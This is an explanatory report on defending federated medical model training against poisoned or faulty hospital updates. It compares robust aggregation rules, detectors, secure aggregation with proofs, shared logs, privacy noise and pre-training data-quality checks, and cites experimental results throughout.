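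Differences between hospitals' data make these rules less effective, even with enough hospitals. *ByzFL* (2025), which describes a software library for testing the rules, recommends first processing the updates to make the honest ones more alike. One way is to average the updates within small random groups of hospitals, but Malkani points out that four hospitals are too few for this, and six form only three groups.

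Some simple statistical filters also fail when there are few hospitals. FedSecure-Chain includes a check that flags a site if its update's similarity to the average update is more than two standard deviations below the mean similarity. With five hospitals, this check can never flag a site. Even if four have identical scores and the fifth scores far lower, the fifth is exactly two standard deviations below the mean, because its own score inflates the standard deviation.

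#### When one hospital has most of the data

The median normally counts every hospital's update equally. A coordinator may prefer to weight the updates by number of cases, as FedAvg does, but then a hospital with more than half the cases always determines the result.

Malkani found this in the skin lesion dataset, one of three public medical datasets that preserve the original division between institutions. It contains photographs from six centres. The other two contain heart disease records from four hospitals and breast cancer records from six regions. The largest skin centre has 53.4% of the training images. With a case-weighted median, its update became the shared update in every round, even when all the centres were honest. Accuracy at the second-largest centre was 43.1%, compared with 74.3% under FedAvg.

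Malkani assumed that hospitals report their case counts truthfully. In the invented federation, hospital E could control a weighted median by claiming more cases than the other four hospitals' total of 9,200.

### How much do the rules help under attack?

Malkani made each hospital the attacker in turn, using flipped labels, reversed updates, random noise and subtler methods. With six institutions and no case weights, an attacker lowered the performance of plain averaging by an average of 8.8 points for breast cancer and 9.4 for skin lesions. The robust rules reduced these losses to 1.5–2.9 points for breast cancer and 2.2–5.5 for skin lesions.

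With four heart disease hospitals, the unweighted robust rules hardly helped. Accuracy under attack was 64.1% to 65.0% with them and 64.3% with plain averaging.

A coordinator that rejects a hospital's bad updates also loses what that hospital's honest data would have taught the model, so some of the loss is unavoidable. Malkani measured this loss by training the same models without the attacking hospital. When the largest skin centre attacked, the unweighted median lost 7.5 points from the missing honest data and another 3.8 from the attack. With case weights, the median lost 25.1 points from the attack itself, which left the model close to guessing.

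These results come from simple models. For the skin lesions, Malkani trained only a final layer on top of a fixed image network, so training the whole network might give different results.

An overall score can also hide a successful attack. *GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) simulated 50 sites, some of which relabelled one class of network traffic as another. When 20% to 25% of the sites did this, models trained with the aggregation rules Krum, the median and the trimmed mean recognised about 5% or less of the targeted class on one dataset. Their overall F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was still 0.70 to 0.74. In a hospital, the targeted class could be a rare cancer. The same rules did much better on two image datasets.

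### Can the coordinator identify the bad hospital?

The median limits a bad hospital's influence without identifying the hospital. A detector is meant to identify it so that somebody can investigate. Medical researchers have tried several detectors, including SecFLH, a 2025 system for health predictions from connected devices. It groups updates by the angles between them and isolates the outliers.

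*The MICCAI Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) Challenge 2024* (Linardos, Pati and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which six teams designed rules for combining updates from models trained on brain tumour scans. The organisers ranked the rules by the accuracy of the tumour outlines and the speed of training, not by resistance to corrupted sites.

#### Six signals on brain MRI

Karami, Kebriaei and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine robust federated learning for heterogeneous brain MRI using multisignal gradient fingerprinting*, combined six measurements of each update:

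- how poorly a network trained on earlier honest updates can reconstruct it
- its cosine similarity to a trusted reference
- its average similarity to the other sites' updates
- its size
- the share of its values with the same sign as the reference
- how much it improves the model on the coordinator's own validation data

A learned module turns these into a trust weight for each site. The researchers tested the system on two public brain MRI collections, divided among ten simulated sites. One contains 6,983 images showing different stages of Alzheimer's disease, and the other, OASIS, contains 436 scanning sessions.

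The table shows detection results when four of ten sites were malicious. Precision is the share of flagged sites that were malicious, and recall is the share of malicious sites that the system flagged. Flagging sites at random would give a precision of about 0.40.

| What the malicious sites did | OASIS: precision | OASIS: recall | Alzheimer's: precision | Alzheimer's: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
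| Multiplied updates by 30 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sent strong noise | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Reversed updates | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Flipped 90% of labels | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.19 |

The system easily detected oversized updates, but it detected reversed updates and flipped labels no better than chance. Flipped labels matter most to a hospital consortium because a faulty data export can produce them by accident.

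The noise result on OASIS also implies that the system flagged honest sites. A recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.67 mean that it flagged about six sites, including two of the six honest ones. Elsewhere, the paper reports 100% precision in a noise test on the Alzheimer's images, but the 100% recall and 80% F1 score it gives for that test imply a precision of 67%.

It is unclear how much the system protects the model. In a single run with updates multiplied by 20, accuracy was 89.1% with the system and 78.8% with undefended averaging. When Karami and colleagues repeated this kind of comparison three times with shorter local training, both methods reached about 64%. When 60% of the sites reversed their updates, the system detected few of them, yet the defended model's accuracy didn't change. Accuracy in this set-up seems to depend little on what the sites send, so it can't show whether the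 defence works.

#### Filtering breast cancer records

FedSecure-Chain filters out suspicious updates, then combines the rest with Krum or the median. Its test divided 569 breast cancer records among ten simulated sites, two of them malicious. The undefended model was 94.2% accurate without an attack.

| Attack | Accuracy without defence | Accuracy with defence | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
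| Flipped labels | 82% | 92.8% | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Altered updates | 75% | 91.3% | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Backdoor | 84% | 93.1% | 0.79 | 0.87 |

These figures may not be measurements. The paper states that the attack success rates "were adjusted to scientifically realistic values" and that "we adopt expected detection scores". The reported recall of 0.90 for flipped labels is also hard to reconcile with the filter, because with two attackers among ten sites, its two-standard-deviation check on cosine similarity can flag at most one of them in any round.

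The test set contained only 86 records, so each record changes the accuracy by more than a percentage point. A consortium should not take these results as evidence that the filter would work among real hospitals.

Detectors are also hard to compare across papers. Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, note that researchers use different datasets, ways of dividing the data, attacks and measures.

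### What can an attacker who knows the rule do?

An attacker can stay within the normal range of honest updates. One method sets each value of the malicious update slightly to one side of the honest average:

malicious value = honest mean − z × honest standard deviation

With z = 1, the intruder in the five-hospital example would send 0.094 instead of −5. The median would drop from 0.105 without the intruder to 0.100 with it, while the plain average of the five values would be 0.103. The median moves further than the average because one extra low value changes which update is in the middle.

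This can make a robust rule worse than no defence. In Malkani's heart disease experiment, the attack lowered accuracy at the worst-served honest hospital by 0.3 points under plain averaging and by 9.5 points under the median. The attacker in this test knew the honest updates. In practice, an attacking hospital would have to estimate them, perhaps from its own data and the changes in the shared model.

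Attackers can also choose a goal that the rule doesn't measure. *Fairis* (2026) describes attacks that keep overall accuracy close to normal but make the model less fair to particular groups. The malicious updates resemble honest ones in size and in their effect on accuracy, so a rule based on distance is unlikely to detect them.

A more elaborate detector is harder to evade, but a well-informed attacker may still manage it. Karami and colleagues gave attackers a copy of the network that reconstructs updates, and the attackers used it to make their own updates look normal. The detector's F1 score fell from 58% to 33%.

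An attacker can exploit reputation scores by behaving well at first. GShield learns what honest updates look like during the first 5 to 15 rounds and assumes that nobody attacks then. If a hospital's data is already corrupt when training begins, GShield could learn to treat that hospital's updates as normal.

### Which honest hospitals lose, and how much?

Few studies report how often a defence excludes honest participants. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) cites work by Touat and colleagues showing that robust rules can filter out honest participants with rare data, particularly from minority groups.

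Malkani provides the most direct medical evidence by running the defences with only honest hospitals. The table shows the average score, not weighted by number of cases, with the score at the worst-served hospital in brackets. The score is accuracy for heart disease, the percentage of patient pairs ranked correctly by survival for breast cancer, and accuracy averaged over lesion types for skin.

| Rule | Heart disease, 4 hospitals | Breast cancer, 6 regions | Skin lesions, 6 centres |
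|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 70.9 (66.6) | 82.0 (64.3) | 49.6 (43.8) |
| Median | 72.8 (69.8) | 79.2 (65.6) | 44.3 (37.1) |
| Krum | Not valid | 69.0 (51.1) | 23.2 (17.7) |
| Multi-Krum | Not valid | 81.2 (63.8) | 48.0 (36.8) |
| Centred clipping | 73.4 (70.7) | 81.9 (64.3) | 49.4 (43.5) |

Multi-Krum gave the fourth-largest skin centre no influence, although the centre was honest and had 1,807 training images. The rule must discard one update per round when f = 1, so without an attacker it discards an honest one. When the largest centre attacked, Multi-Krum rejected it and kept the fourth-largest. The resulting model scored 2 points higher than one trained with the same rule and no attacker, but without the largest centre.

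Both small and large hospitals can lose influence. In the heart disease data, the hospital that lost influence was the Swiss one, which had only 30 training patients and sent the most unusual updates. In the skin data, the median reduced the largest centre's influence to about half of an equal share. Smaller centres sometimes gained; accuracy at the smallest rose from 76.6% with plain averaging to 91.3% with the geometric median.

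Excluding a hospital from training can make the model much less accurate for that hospital's patients. Malkani tested models on patients from a hospital left out of training. Accuracy was up to 34 points lower for heart disease and up to 42 points lower for skin lesions than when the hospital took part. A hospital whose updates the coordinator always rejected would be in much the same position, even if it still received the shared model.

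Outside medicine, *FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) directly counted how many honest updates a filter rejected. The study used a form of federated learning that enlarges updates from poorly served sites so that the model improves for them. A filter that rejected the largest updates removed 22% to 36% of honest updates from the worst-served fifth of sites, and up to 92% under one attack. It caught only 61% to 69% of malicious updates. The filter might reject fewer honest updates from poorly served sites under FedAvg, which doesn't enlarge those updates.

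Their own method, FUSE, gives the coordinator 20 trusted examples of each class and checks whether an update could come from some mixture of those classes. Averaged over seven attacks, it rejected at most 10% of the honest updates from the worst-served fifth of sites, and it caught 86% to nearly 100% of the malicious ones. Its guarantees assume that each class looks the same at every site, which would not be true if hospitals had different scanners or patients at different stages of disease.

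FUSE also shows that an overly cautious coordinator can reject honest sites. When the coordinator prepared for four attackers and there were none, honest sites' influence fell, in the worst case, from 84% to 61% of what the fairness scheme had intended.

Malkani recommends centred clipping without case weights as the best compromise. It barely lowered scores when all hospitals were honest, and an attack by the largest hospital did at most 2.9 points of direct damage for heart disease and skin lesions, but 8.7 points for breast cancer. However, with honest skin centres, centred clipping had an average score of 49.4 without case weights, compared with 54.6 with them.

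Whichever rule a consortium chooses, the coordinator can respond to an unusual update from hospital E by limiting E's influence for that round. It can then ask about E's patients, scanners and recent data exports before deciding whether to exclude it.

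## How can updates be checked when the coordinator cannot see them?

The coordinator can limit or question an unusual update from hospital E only if it can see that update. But an update can reveal information about the patients whose data produced it, so a consortium may prefer secure aggregation, which shows the coordinator only the sum of the updates. The coordinator then can't use the median, Krum or similar rules. Several methods restore some of the lost checks, but each has drawbacks and gaps.

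### How secure aggregation hides an update

Suppose three hospitals, P, Q and R, have updates of 2, 5 and −1 to one parameter. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one hospital adds to its update and the other subtracts.

| Hospital | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | +7 (with Q), +3 (with R) | 12 |
| Q | 5 | −7 (with P), +4 (with R) | 2 |
| R | −1 | −3 (with P), −4 (with Q) | −8 |

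The coordinator adds 12, 2 and −8 and gets 6, which is the sum of the real updates because the masks cancel. P sends the largest number even though Q has the largest update. Real systems draw masks from a huge range and let the arithmetic wrap around, as hours do on a clock, so a masked number reveals nothing by itself. If a hospital drops out, its masks no longer cancel, so the hospitals give one another pieces of the secrets in advance, and the coordinator uses these to remove the leftover masks.

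The protection is weaker in small groups. Q and R together can subtract their own updates from the total of 6 and learn P's.

Suppose R sends a poisoned update of 500. After masking, it sends 493, and the total is 507. With realistic masks, 493 would look no more unusual than any other number. The coordinator can see that the total is implausible but not which hospital is responsible. A subtler poisoned update would leave the total looking normal. As *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes, masking protects the updates but prevents anyone from auditing them.

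In principle, the coordinator could compute the median of encrypted updates. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) explains why this takes so much computation. Sorting values to find the median normally takes different steps for different data, and those steps would reveal something about the numbers. An encrypted version must therefore always do the worst-case amount of work, even to compare two values.

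### Proving that a hidden update is within a bound

A cheaper option is for each hospital to prove that its hidden update doesn't exceed an agreed limit. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, do this with commitments and zero-knowledge proofs. A commitment works like a sealed envelope: nobody else can read the number inside, and the hospital can't change it later. In simplified form, the commitment to one parameter is:

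commitment = g^u × h^r

Here u is the update, rounded to a whole number, r is the hospital's total mask, and g and h are public values. Multiplying commitments adds the exponents. The total masks of P, Q and R are 10, −3 and −7, so the product of their commitments is:

g^(2 + 5 − 1) × h^(10 − 3 − 7) = g^6

The coordinator can find the total, 6, by searching through the plausible values. Each hospital also proves that its own u lies within the limit. If the limit were 10, hospital R could not produce a valid proof for a u of 500, and the coordinator would know that R was at fault.

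The coordinator can ask the hospitals how large their updates are and set the limit at 1.5 times the median. One false report has little effect on the median. But an honest hospital with unusual patients has to shrink its update to meet the limit, as it would under ordinary norm clipping.

For a model with 262,000 parameters, the proofs took each site about 155 seconds per round on a fast machine. Each site sent 51 to 75 MB, about 50 to 70 times as much as without protection. Both the time and the data grow in proportion to the number of parameters, so ResNet-18, with about 11 million, would need nearly two hours of proving and 2 to 3 GB per site in every round. Checking only a random selection of parameters cut the proving time for one type of limit from 154 seconds to 9. The coordinator chooses the selection after the hospitals have committed to their updates. This method assumes that a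 harmful update breaks the limit in at least 0.5% of its parameters.

#### What a small update can still do

The limit stopped model replacement in a single round, but not a site that attacked in every round and targeted rare cases. One such site trained the model to read European-style sevens as ones, and the attack worked half the time after 75 rounds. A similar attack on photographs of aircraft took 500 rounds. Attacks on common cases succeeded less than 10% of the time.

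Lycklama and colleagues consider persistent attackers unlikely because their server picks sites at random from a large pool, which a small consortium doesn't do. Attacks on ordinary images of the digit seven almost always failed when the attacker controlled up to 6.6% of the sites in a round, but worked more than half the time at 26.7%. One hospital in a consortium of five equal hospitals makes up 20%, which is between those two levels.

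#### Richer checks and fewer messages

EIFFeL lets hospitals agree on any public test that applies to one update at a time, such as a size limit or a comparison with a public reference. Each hospital splits its update, along with a proof that the update passes the test, into shares. The other hospitals verify the proof together without seeing the update. EIFFeL can't reproduce Krum or the median this way, because both compare updates from different hospitals.

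Each round took 2.4 seconds for a handwritten-digit model with 100 sites, 10% of them malicious. The work per site grows with the square of the number of sites, which is a serious drawback for phones but hardly matters for five hospitals.

EIFFeL also removes bad updates and continues the round. A system that can only detect cheating has to abandon the round, so one hospital could block training indefinitely. ACORN, a 2023 system by Bell and colleagues, has one version that only detects cheating and another that removes bad updates. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) reports that the second version needs 9 to 13 message exchanges to add up one set of updates from 1,000 sites, while the paper's own system needs three, with about 1.6 times as much computation per site.

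Armadillo guarantees that cheating sites can affect the total only by misreporting their updates within the allowed range. That still permits the slow attack on rare cases. Its tests also assumed that at most 5% of sites were corrupt, so a consortium of five sites would need different settings to withstand even one corrupt site.

Using two coordinators reduces the computation the proofs need. In *PRECAD* (2021), each site splits its update between two servers, which jointly check the update's size without either server seeing the update itself. The updates stay private only if the servers don't collude. Lycklama and colleagues report that companies have struggled to arrange this, but two hospitals with separate management might be able to.

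### Proving that the coordinator followed the rule

The coordinator may also cheat, by dropping a hospital's update or changing the weights. Lesaignoux and colleagues address this problem, but their coordinator sees every update. The hospitals publish commitments to their updates. The coordinator compares each update's direction with that of the sum, discards updates whose similarity is below a threshold and averages the rest. It then publishes a proof that it applied these steps correctly to every update that arrived on time.

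They replaced the median with this simpler filter to keep the proofs practical. Averaged over several attacks and three non-medical datasets, accuracy with the filter was 2.7 percentage points below that of a clean run, compared with 2.8 points below with the median. At the scale they tested, proofs took minutes and hundreds of megabytes, which they consider acceptable for MRI or CT projects.

The design hides which updates the coordinator rejected, even from the hospitals that sent them, to avoid helping attackers adjust their updates. A children's hospital could therefore have its updates rejected in every round without finding out. Revealing the rejections would make the proofs simpler and let the hospital object.

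### Grouping hospitals

Another compromise is to use secure aggregation within small groups. The coordinator sees one total per group and takes the median of the group averages. This needs little extra computation, but it only shows whether a group's total is unusual.

A small consortium has too few hospitals for a median across groups to work. The median needs at least three groups to withstand one bad group. If each group has three hospitals, so that no member can work out another's update alone, the consortium needs nine. One bad hospital also makes the other two in its group lose their influence on the result. Five hospitals can form at most two groups of two or more, and the median of two values is their average.

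Changing the groups each round would help identify a hospital that sends bad updates, because whichever group included it would have an unusual total. But the coordinator could also combine totals from overlapping groups to estimate individual hospitals' updates, especially if these changed little between rounds.

### Protected hardware

Some processors can run a program in an isolated area whose contents the machine's owner can't read or change. The processor also produces an attestation, a signed statement containing a fingerprint of the program it loaded. A hospital can compare that fingerprint with the fingerprint of the code the consortium approved.

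Hospitals could encrypt their updates so that only an approved program at the coordinator can open them. The program could then run Krum or the median as usual and release only the result. Lesaignoux and colleagues cite one such system, SEAR. Attestation at a hospital could show that the approved training code produced the update and that nobody scaled it afterwards. In split learning, attestation could show that the coordinator used the agreed loss, which a hospital otherwise has to infer from the gradients.

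Hardware attestation avoids the computation that large cryptographic proofs require, but each participant using it needs a chip that supports it. The consortium also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such chips. Attestation identifies the code but doesn't show that it is free of faults, and the approved code will train on whatever records the hospital gives it, even if they are wrong.

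### Signed and shared logs

A log makes it hard for a hospital to deny having sent a bad update, though it can't stop the update. Each hospital signs a hash of its update, a short fingerprint that changes if the update does. In a blockchain, every member keeps a copy of the log and each block includes the hash of the previous one, so nobody can rewrite an old entry without the others noticing.

*Secure healthcare data management using federated learning, blockchain, and explainable artificial intelligence* (Bhardwaj and Sumangali, 2026), a review of 26 studies, lists delays and poor scaling among the problems with blockchains, particularly those that make members solve computational puzzles. Five hospitals that know one another probably don't need a blockchain. Lesaignoux and colleagues note that an ordinary broadcast channel can be enough when participants know one another and audit the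 coordinator together.

#### PoCQ: hospitals checking one another

Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury (2026), in *PoCQ*, designed a log-based system for hospitals without a central coordinator. One round works as follows.

1. Each hospital trains the model and publishes a signed hash of its update, along with the size of the change in each of the model's four blocks of parameters.
2. When all hashes are in, it sends the update to four to six other hospitals. A public formula picks these validators, so nobody can choose who checks them.
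3. Each validator compares the update with the median of the others it holds. It rejects the update if at least two blocks changed by more than 2.5 times or less than 0.1 times the median, or if the update points clearly against the median direction.
4. The validator publishes its vote and the measurements behind it. Anyone can recompute the size test from the log. A rejected hospital can challenge the direction test, and the validator must then disclose the updates it used.
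5. The hospitals combine the accepted updates, giving more weight to members with a good record.

A member is permanently expelled if it provably breaks the rules, for example by publishing a vote that contradicts its own measurements. If its updates only look unusual, it is temporarily suspended.

The tests were simulations in which Abed and colleagues divided the bowel tissue images from MedMNIST among 20 sites, four of them malicious. The table shows the results when the sites had different mixes of tissue types.

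| Attack | Malicious updates excluded | Honest updates excluded | Accuracy with PoCQ | Accuracy with FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.5% | 77.6% | 77.6% |
| Random noise | 93% | 0.3% | 76.8% | 74.7% |
| Reversed updates | 91% | 0% | 77.2% | 67.9% |
| Fang (tuned against an assumed combining rule) | 7.5% | 4.6% | 76.4% | 76.8% |
| Min-Max (no further out than honest updates) | 5% | 0.7% | 76.3% | 75.6% |
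| LIE (a small shift from the honest average) | 0% | 0.1% | 76.7% | 77.0% |

PoCQ detected crude attacks but missed most of the subtle ones, though these did little damage at this share of attackers. The subtle attackers could see every honest update, which PoCQ itself would not allow. When half the sites reversed their updates, accuracy fell to 13%.

The log worked best against dishonest validators. PoCQ removed all of them and no honest ones, even when dishonest validators made up nine of the 20 sites. It also caught every site that resubmitted an old update or copied another site's exactly, but missed every site that slightly altered its copy. The whole procedure made each round about 8% longer.

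PoCQ does not provide the secrecy of secure aggregation, since validators see individual updates in full. In a consortium of five hospitals, with at least four validators checking each hospital's updates, every hospital would see every other hospital's updates.

### What does privacy noise do to poisoning?

Hospitals can also protect updates with differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the result reveals little about any one patient. In the local version, each hospital adds the noise before sending anything. A number, ε, sets the strength of the protection:

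probability of a result with a record ≤ e^ε × probability of the same result without it

At ε = 0.75, including the record can make a result at most about 2.1 times as likely. At ε = 13, the factor is about 440,000, which is a very weak guarantee.

Adding noise can make poisoning less effective. A common method limits the influence of each training case and then adds noise, which makes it harder for the model to memorise a few unusual examples. Naseri and colleagues found in 2022 that both local and central differential privacy can reduce the effect of backdoors.

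Noise can also help an attacker. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy*, tested attacks meant to ruin the whole model. With two malicious sites out of 20 and plain averaging, the error rate on handwritten digits under one common method rose from 5% to at least 85%, which is close to guessing. The coordinator can't easily test noisy updates for accuracy or size. Noise also makes honest updates differ more from one another, so malicious ones are harder to detect.

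Robust aggregation often failed too. The coordinator set Multi-Krum to withstand eight malicious sites, but under two of the three privacy methods, just three raised the error rate above 60%. These attackers could see the honest sites' noisy updates. At ε = 0.75, compromising 5% to 10% of sites made attacks highly effective under those two methods. Some of the extra error probably came from the noise itself, since strong noise can stop a model from learning even without an attack.

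The two findings are compatible because the attackers had different goals. Noise may weaken a backdoor while making general sabotage easier. Wang and colleagues used everyday images divided almost evenly among sites, so their thresholds may not hold for hospitals. A consortium that adds noise should repeat its poisoning tests at the ε it plans to use.

### A valid proof can cover false labels

Suppose a faulty export at hospital E swaps the labels "pneumonia" and "normal". E trains with the approved code on attested hardware. Its update is within the limit, its signature is valid, and the coordinator proves that it averaged the updates correctly. All the checks pass, but the shared model has learned from false labels. These methods can show that the hospitals and the coordinator performed the agreed computation, but not that the labels were true.

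Abed and colleagues make the same criticism of FedPoP, a system that proves that a site did its training. They say it can't distinguish training on sound data from training on corrupted data. Their own tests don't show whether PoCQ can, because all five poisoning attacks altered the updates and none used false labels.

A log can still help a later investigation. If E publishes a hash of its training data before the first round, its staff can afterwards confirm that the records they are examining are the ones E hashed. Someone with access to the scans then has to check the labels.

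## What should a hospital's data and software pass before the first round?

Before the first round, a hospital should check its records against fixed rules, freeze and count the list of cases it will train on, and have experts relabel a random sample. It should also train a trial model on its own data and install the same signed software as the other sites. Most of these checks are for honest mistakes rather than attacks.

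| Honest fault | Example | Check most likely to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | An export swaps "pneumonia" and "normal" | Trial model, relabelling |
| Inconsistent labels | Two hospitals use different thresholds for an enlarged heart | Relabelling |
| Missing structures | An annotator outlines a large tumour and overlooks two small ones | Relabelling |
| Flipped orientation | A conversion program mirrors the scan but not its tumour outline | Trial model, viewing a few cases |
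| Wrong units | A field for inches contains centimetres | Plausibility rules |
| Differing preprocessing | One site removes the skull from brain scans and another leaves it in | Shared test scan |
| Same patient at two sites | A patient has scans at a local hospital and at a cancer centre | Comparing coded identifiers |

### What went wrong in the FeTS federation

The FeTS brain tumour federation had faults like these despite careful preparation. *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (Pati, Baid and colleagues, 2022) reports that the organisers gave every site a written protocol for outlining tumours, with pictures of common errors. They also held training sessions and supplied software that prepared all scans the same way and drafted the outlines. Specialists at each site then corrected the drafts.

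The organisers looked for remaining faults by inspecting the model's scores by hand. During training, they could find and correct a fault only if it clearly lowered the shared model's overall score. They found subtler faults after training, by looking for sites where the model scored poorly. Unidentified faults also caused downtime during training, although the paper doesn't report how much.

One of the faults that surfaced late was at Site 48, which had incorrect tumour outlines. The model's scores there were unstable and well below the federation's average. A low score at one site can mean that the model is bad at outlining that hospital's tumours, or that the hospital's own outlines, which serve as the answer key, are wrong. A small sample of scans that Site 48 shared contained similar outlining errors.

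Pati and colleagues conclude from the shared model's continued improvement that federated learning is robust to data quality problems. Site 48 is weak evidence for this because it had only 46 cases, about 0.8% of the total across the training sites. Hospital E in the invented federation has ten times that weight. Pati and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't know how much better the model would have been without the faulty data.

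A later check found widespread errors. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest whose test scans came partly from the same federation. Afterwards, one organiser looked through the 1,201 cases that 16 institutions were able to share and found major annotation errors in 125 (10.4%), with a median of five per institution. The errors included empty outlines, duplicate scans and scans that the software had aligned badly or stripped of the wrong tissue. In 43 cases, annotators had labelled blood as active tumour.

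Removing the faulty cases did not significantly change the contest results. Models can also learn to perform well despite some errors in their training labels. Pati and colleagues cite a blinded comparison in which 20 neuroradiologists, on average, rated a model's outlines above those drawn by the kind of expert operators who had produced its training labels. But models probably tolerate errors best when the errors are random. If many annotators label blood as tumour, the model will learn to do so too, and Zenk and colleagues found this mistake in the contest's training data.

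### How much do ordinary labelling differences cost?

Even competent annotators disagree. *Improving Multiple Sclerosis Lesion Segmentation Across Clinical Sites* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that most label noise in multiple sclerosis scans consisted of differing boundaries and missed lesions.

*Federated Medical Image Segmentation under Real-World Label Noise* (Bujotzek, Bounias and colleagues, 2026) measured how such differences affect federated training. The study used six collections of medical images with real labelling differences and divided each among three to five simulated sites. In five collections, the "noisy" label for an image was one randomly chosen annotator's outline, and the "clean" label was a consensus of several annotators. In the sixth, software produced the noisy outlines and experts produced the clean ones. Many hospitals would have noisy labels in this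 sense, because only one person labels each scan.

They compared four scenarios:

- every site had clean labels
- every site had noisy labels
- some sites had only noisy labels and the others only clean ones
- about half the labels at every site were noisy

They compared FedAvg with four methods designed for noisy labels. FedSelect performed best overall. It uses the course of training to estimate how useful each case is, then chooses cases and weights sites accordingly. The table shows Dice overlap with the clean labels, multiplied by 100.

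| Images | Clean labels, FedAvg | Some sites noisy, FedAvg | Some sites noisy, FedSelect | All noisy, FedAvg | All noisy, FedSelect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest CT | 56.4 | 52.6 | 53.1 | 49.5 | 50.3 |
| Retina photographs | 93.2 | 89.0 | 88.8 | 86.1 | 86.2 |
| Prostate tissue | 32.1 | 32.4 | 32.1 | 30.6 | 30.9 |
| Mouse tumours, micro-CT | 92.5 | 91.0 | 91.4 | 90.5 | 90.7 |
| MRI (MMIS) | 81.2 | 77.4 | 79.8 | 74.8 | 76.7 |
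| MRI (MAMA-MIA) | 68.3 | 63.3 | 66.4 | 63.1 | 67.8 |

In each scenario, FedSelect beat FedAvg by an average of 1.0 to 1.5 points across the six collections. Few of the gains in Dice were statistically significant, and most of those that were came from a different method, IOP-FL, which adapts the model to each site. FedSelect's significant gains were mostly in finding separate structures, such as individual tumours. Its advantage was as large with clean labels as with noisy ones, so part of it may be unrelated to noise.

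With FedAvg, going from all noisy to all clean labels raised the average by nearly 5 points, while switching to FedSelect and keeping the noisy labels raised it by 1.3 points. A consortium with limited time should therefore improve its labels before switching methods.

Label noise seems to do more harm when it is concentrated at particular sites. On chest CT, the score fell from 56.4 to 52.6 when every label at two of the four sites was noisy, which was 29% of all labels. When half the labels at every site were noisy, the score was 56.7. Perhaps clean labels at the same site counteract the noisy ones during local training.

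Bujotzek and colleagues warn that a site's noisy labels may show up only as falling performance, since nobody outside the hospital can inspect them. Many methods for finding bad labels compare errors across all the data or use a clean validation set, and a federation often can do neither. The effects of poor labels can also look like those of unusual scanners or patients.

A consortium can also correct labels automatically during training. Bai and colleagues' method changes the label at a point in the scan if the model confidently predicts a different one. This could erase a rare finding that the model hasn't yet learned to recognise, so the consortium should keep the original labels and review the changes.

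### Rules for the records

Established health data networks already run automatic checks on their members' records. PCORnet (2026), a US research network, publishes a list of checks that applies from July 2026. Members must pass the "required" checks but may fail an "investigative" check if they explain why.

Conformance checks test whether the records have the right structure. PCORnet's members fail if any table contains a patient who is missing from the main patient list, or if more than 5% of hospital visits belong to more than one patient. Plausibility checks test whether the values make sense. For example, PCORnet flags a member if more than 5% of patients have illogical dates, such as treatment before birth. All of its current plausibility checks are investigative.

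OHDSI, an international network, offers a free tool called the Data Quality Dashboard. *Introduction to the OHDSI DataQualityDashboard* (Sadowski, 2024) describes its 26 types of check, which expand into more than 4,000 individual checks. One counts prostate cancer records that belong to women. Others count kidney function results in the wrong unit, or calcium levels outside the biologically possible range set by physicians. OHDSI divides the checks by severity. "Fatal" checks should never fail, while a hospital generally needs to adjust the thresholds of "characterization" checks to suit its own data.

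Such rules catch some unit errors and miss others. PCORnet flags a member if more than 10% of heights are below 21 or above 76 inches. A hospital that enters heights in centimetres will be flagged, because an adult of 170 cm appears to be 170 inches tall. But the limits for weight are 0 and 350 pounds, so an 80 kg adult recorded as 80 pounds falls within them. A consortium should therefore also compare each site's average adult weight with the other sites' averages.

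The thresholds are also lenient for training a model. At hospital E, 5% of cases is 40 patients. PCORnet has retired its check for unusual median laboratory results, a check that a consortium training on laboratory data would probably want.

#### Rules for images

The PCORnet and OHDSI checks are for tables of records, so an imaging consortium has to write its own rules. It can specify the image size, the spacing between points, the scan types and the permitted label values. In FeTS, for example, label 1 meant dead tissue in the tumour, 2 meant swelling and 4 meant active tumour. A check for permitted values would catch a site that used 3 for active tumour, but it would miss a site that swapped 1 and 2, because both values are valid.

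A flipped scan can also pass every format rule, and the harm depends on whether the tumour outline is flipped with it. The FeTS software deliberately flipped scans and outlines together during training to add variety, so a site that mirrored both by accident might do little damage. If only the scan is mirrored, the outline of a tumour on one side of the brain falls on healthy tissue from the other side. Someone at the hospital should view a few scans with their outlines on top.

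#### Patients at more than one site

A patient who appears at two sites counts twice in training. If one site uses the patient's scan for training and the other uses it for testing, the model's test score may also be too high. Pati and colleagues avoided a similar problem with the public scans they used for the starting model. They removed all public cases from hospitals that were also joining the federation, which left 231 cases.

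To find patients who appear at more than one hospital, each site can use a shared secret key to turn names and dates of birth into codes. The same patient then gets the same code everywhere, and a trusted party can look for matches without seeing the names. A spelling mistake changes the code, so this will miss some patients. Different people can also get the same code. PCORnet flags a member if more than 10% of the values in any of its code fields belong to multiple patients.

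### Freezing the list of cases

Once the records pass the rules, the hospital should make a manifest, a list of every case in its training and test sets. For each case, the manifest includes a coded patient number and the hashes of the image and label files. The hospital then hashes the whole manifest, signs the hash and sends only the signed hash to the coordinator, so no patient data leaves the site.

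Staff can use the manifest to detect changes made after the checks. If a later export replaces 300 labels, the hashes of those files will no longer match, so staff can see which 300 to examine. Identical hashes within the manifest also reveal exact duplicates, though not the same scan saved in two formats. Hashes can't show whether a label was already wrong when the manifest was made.

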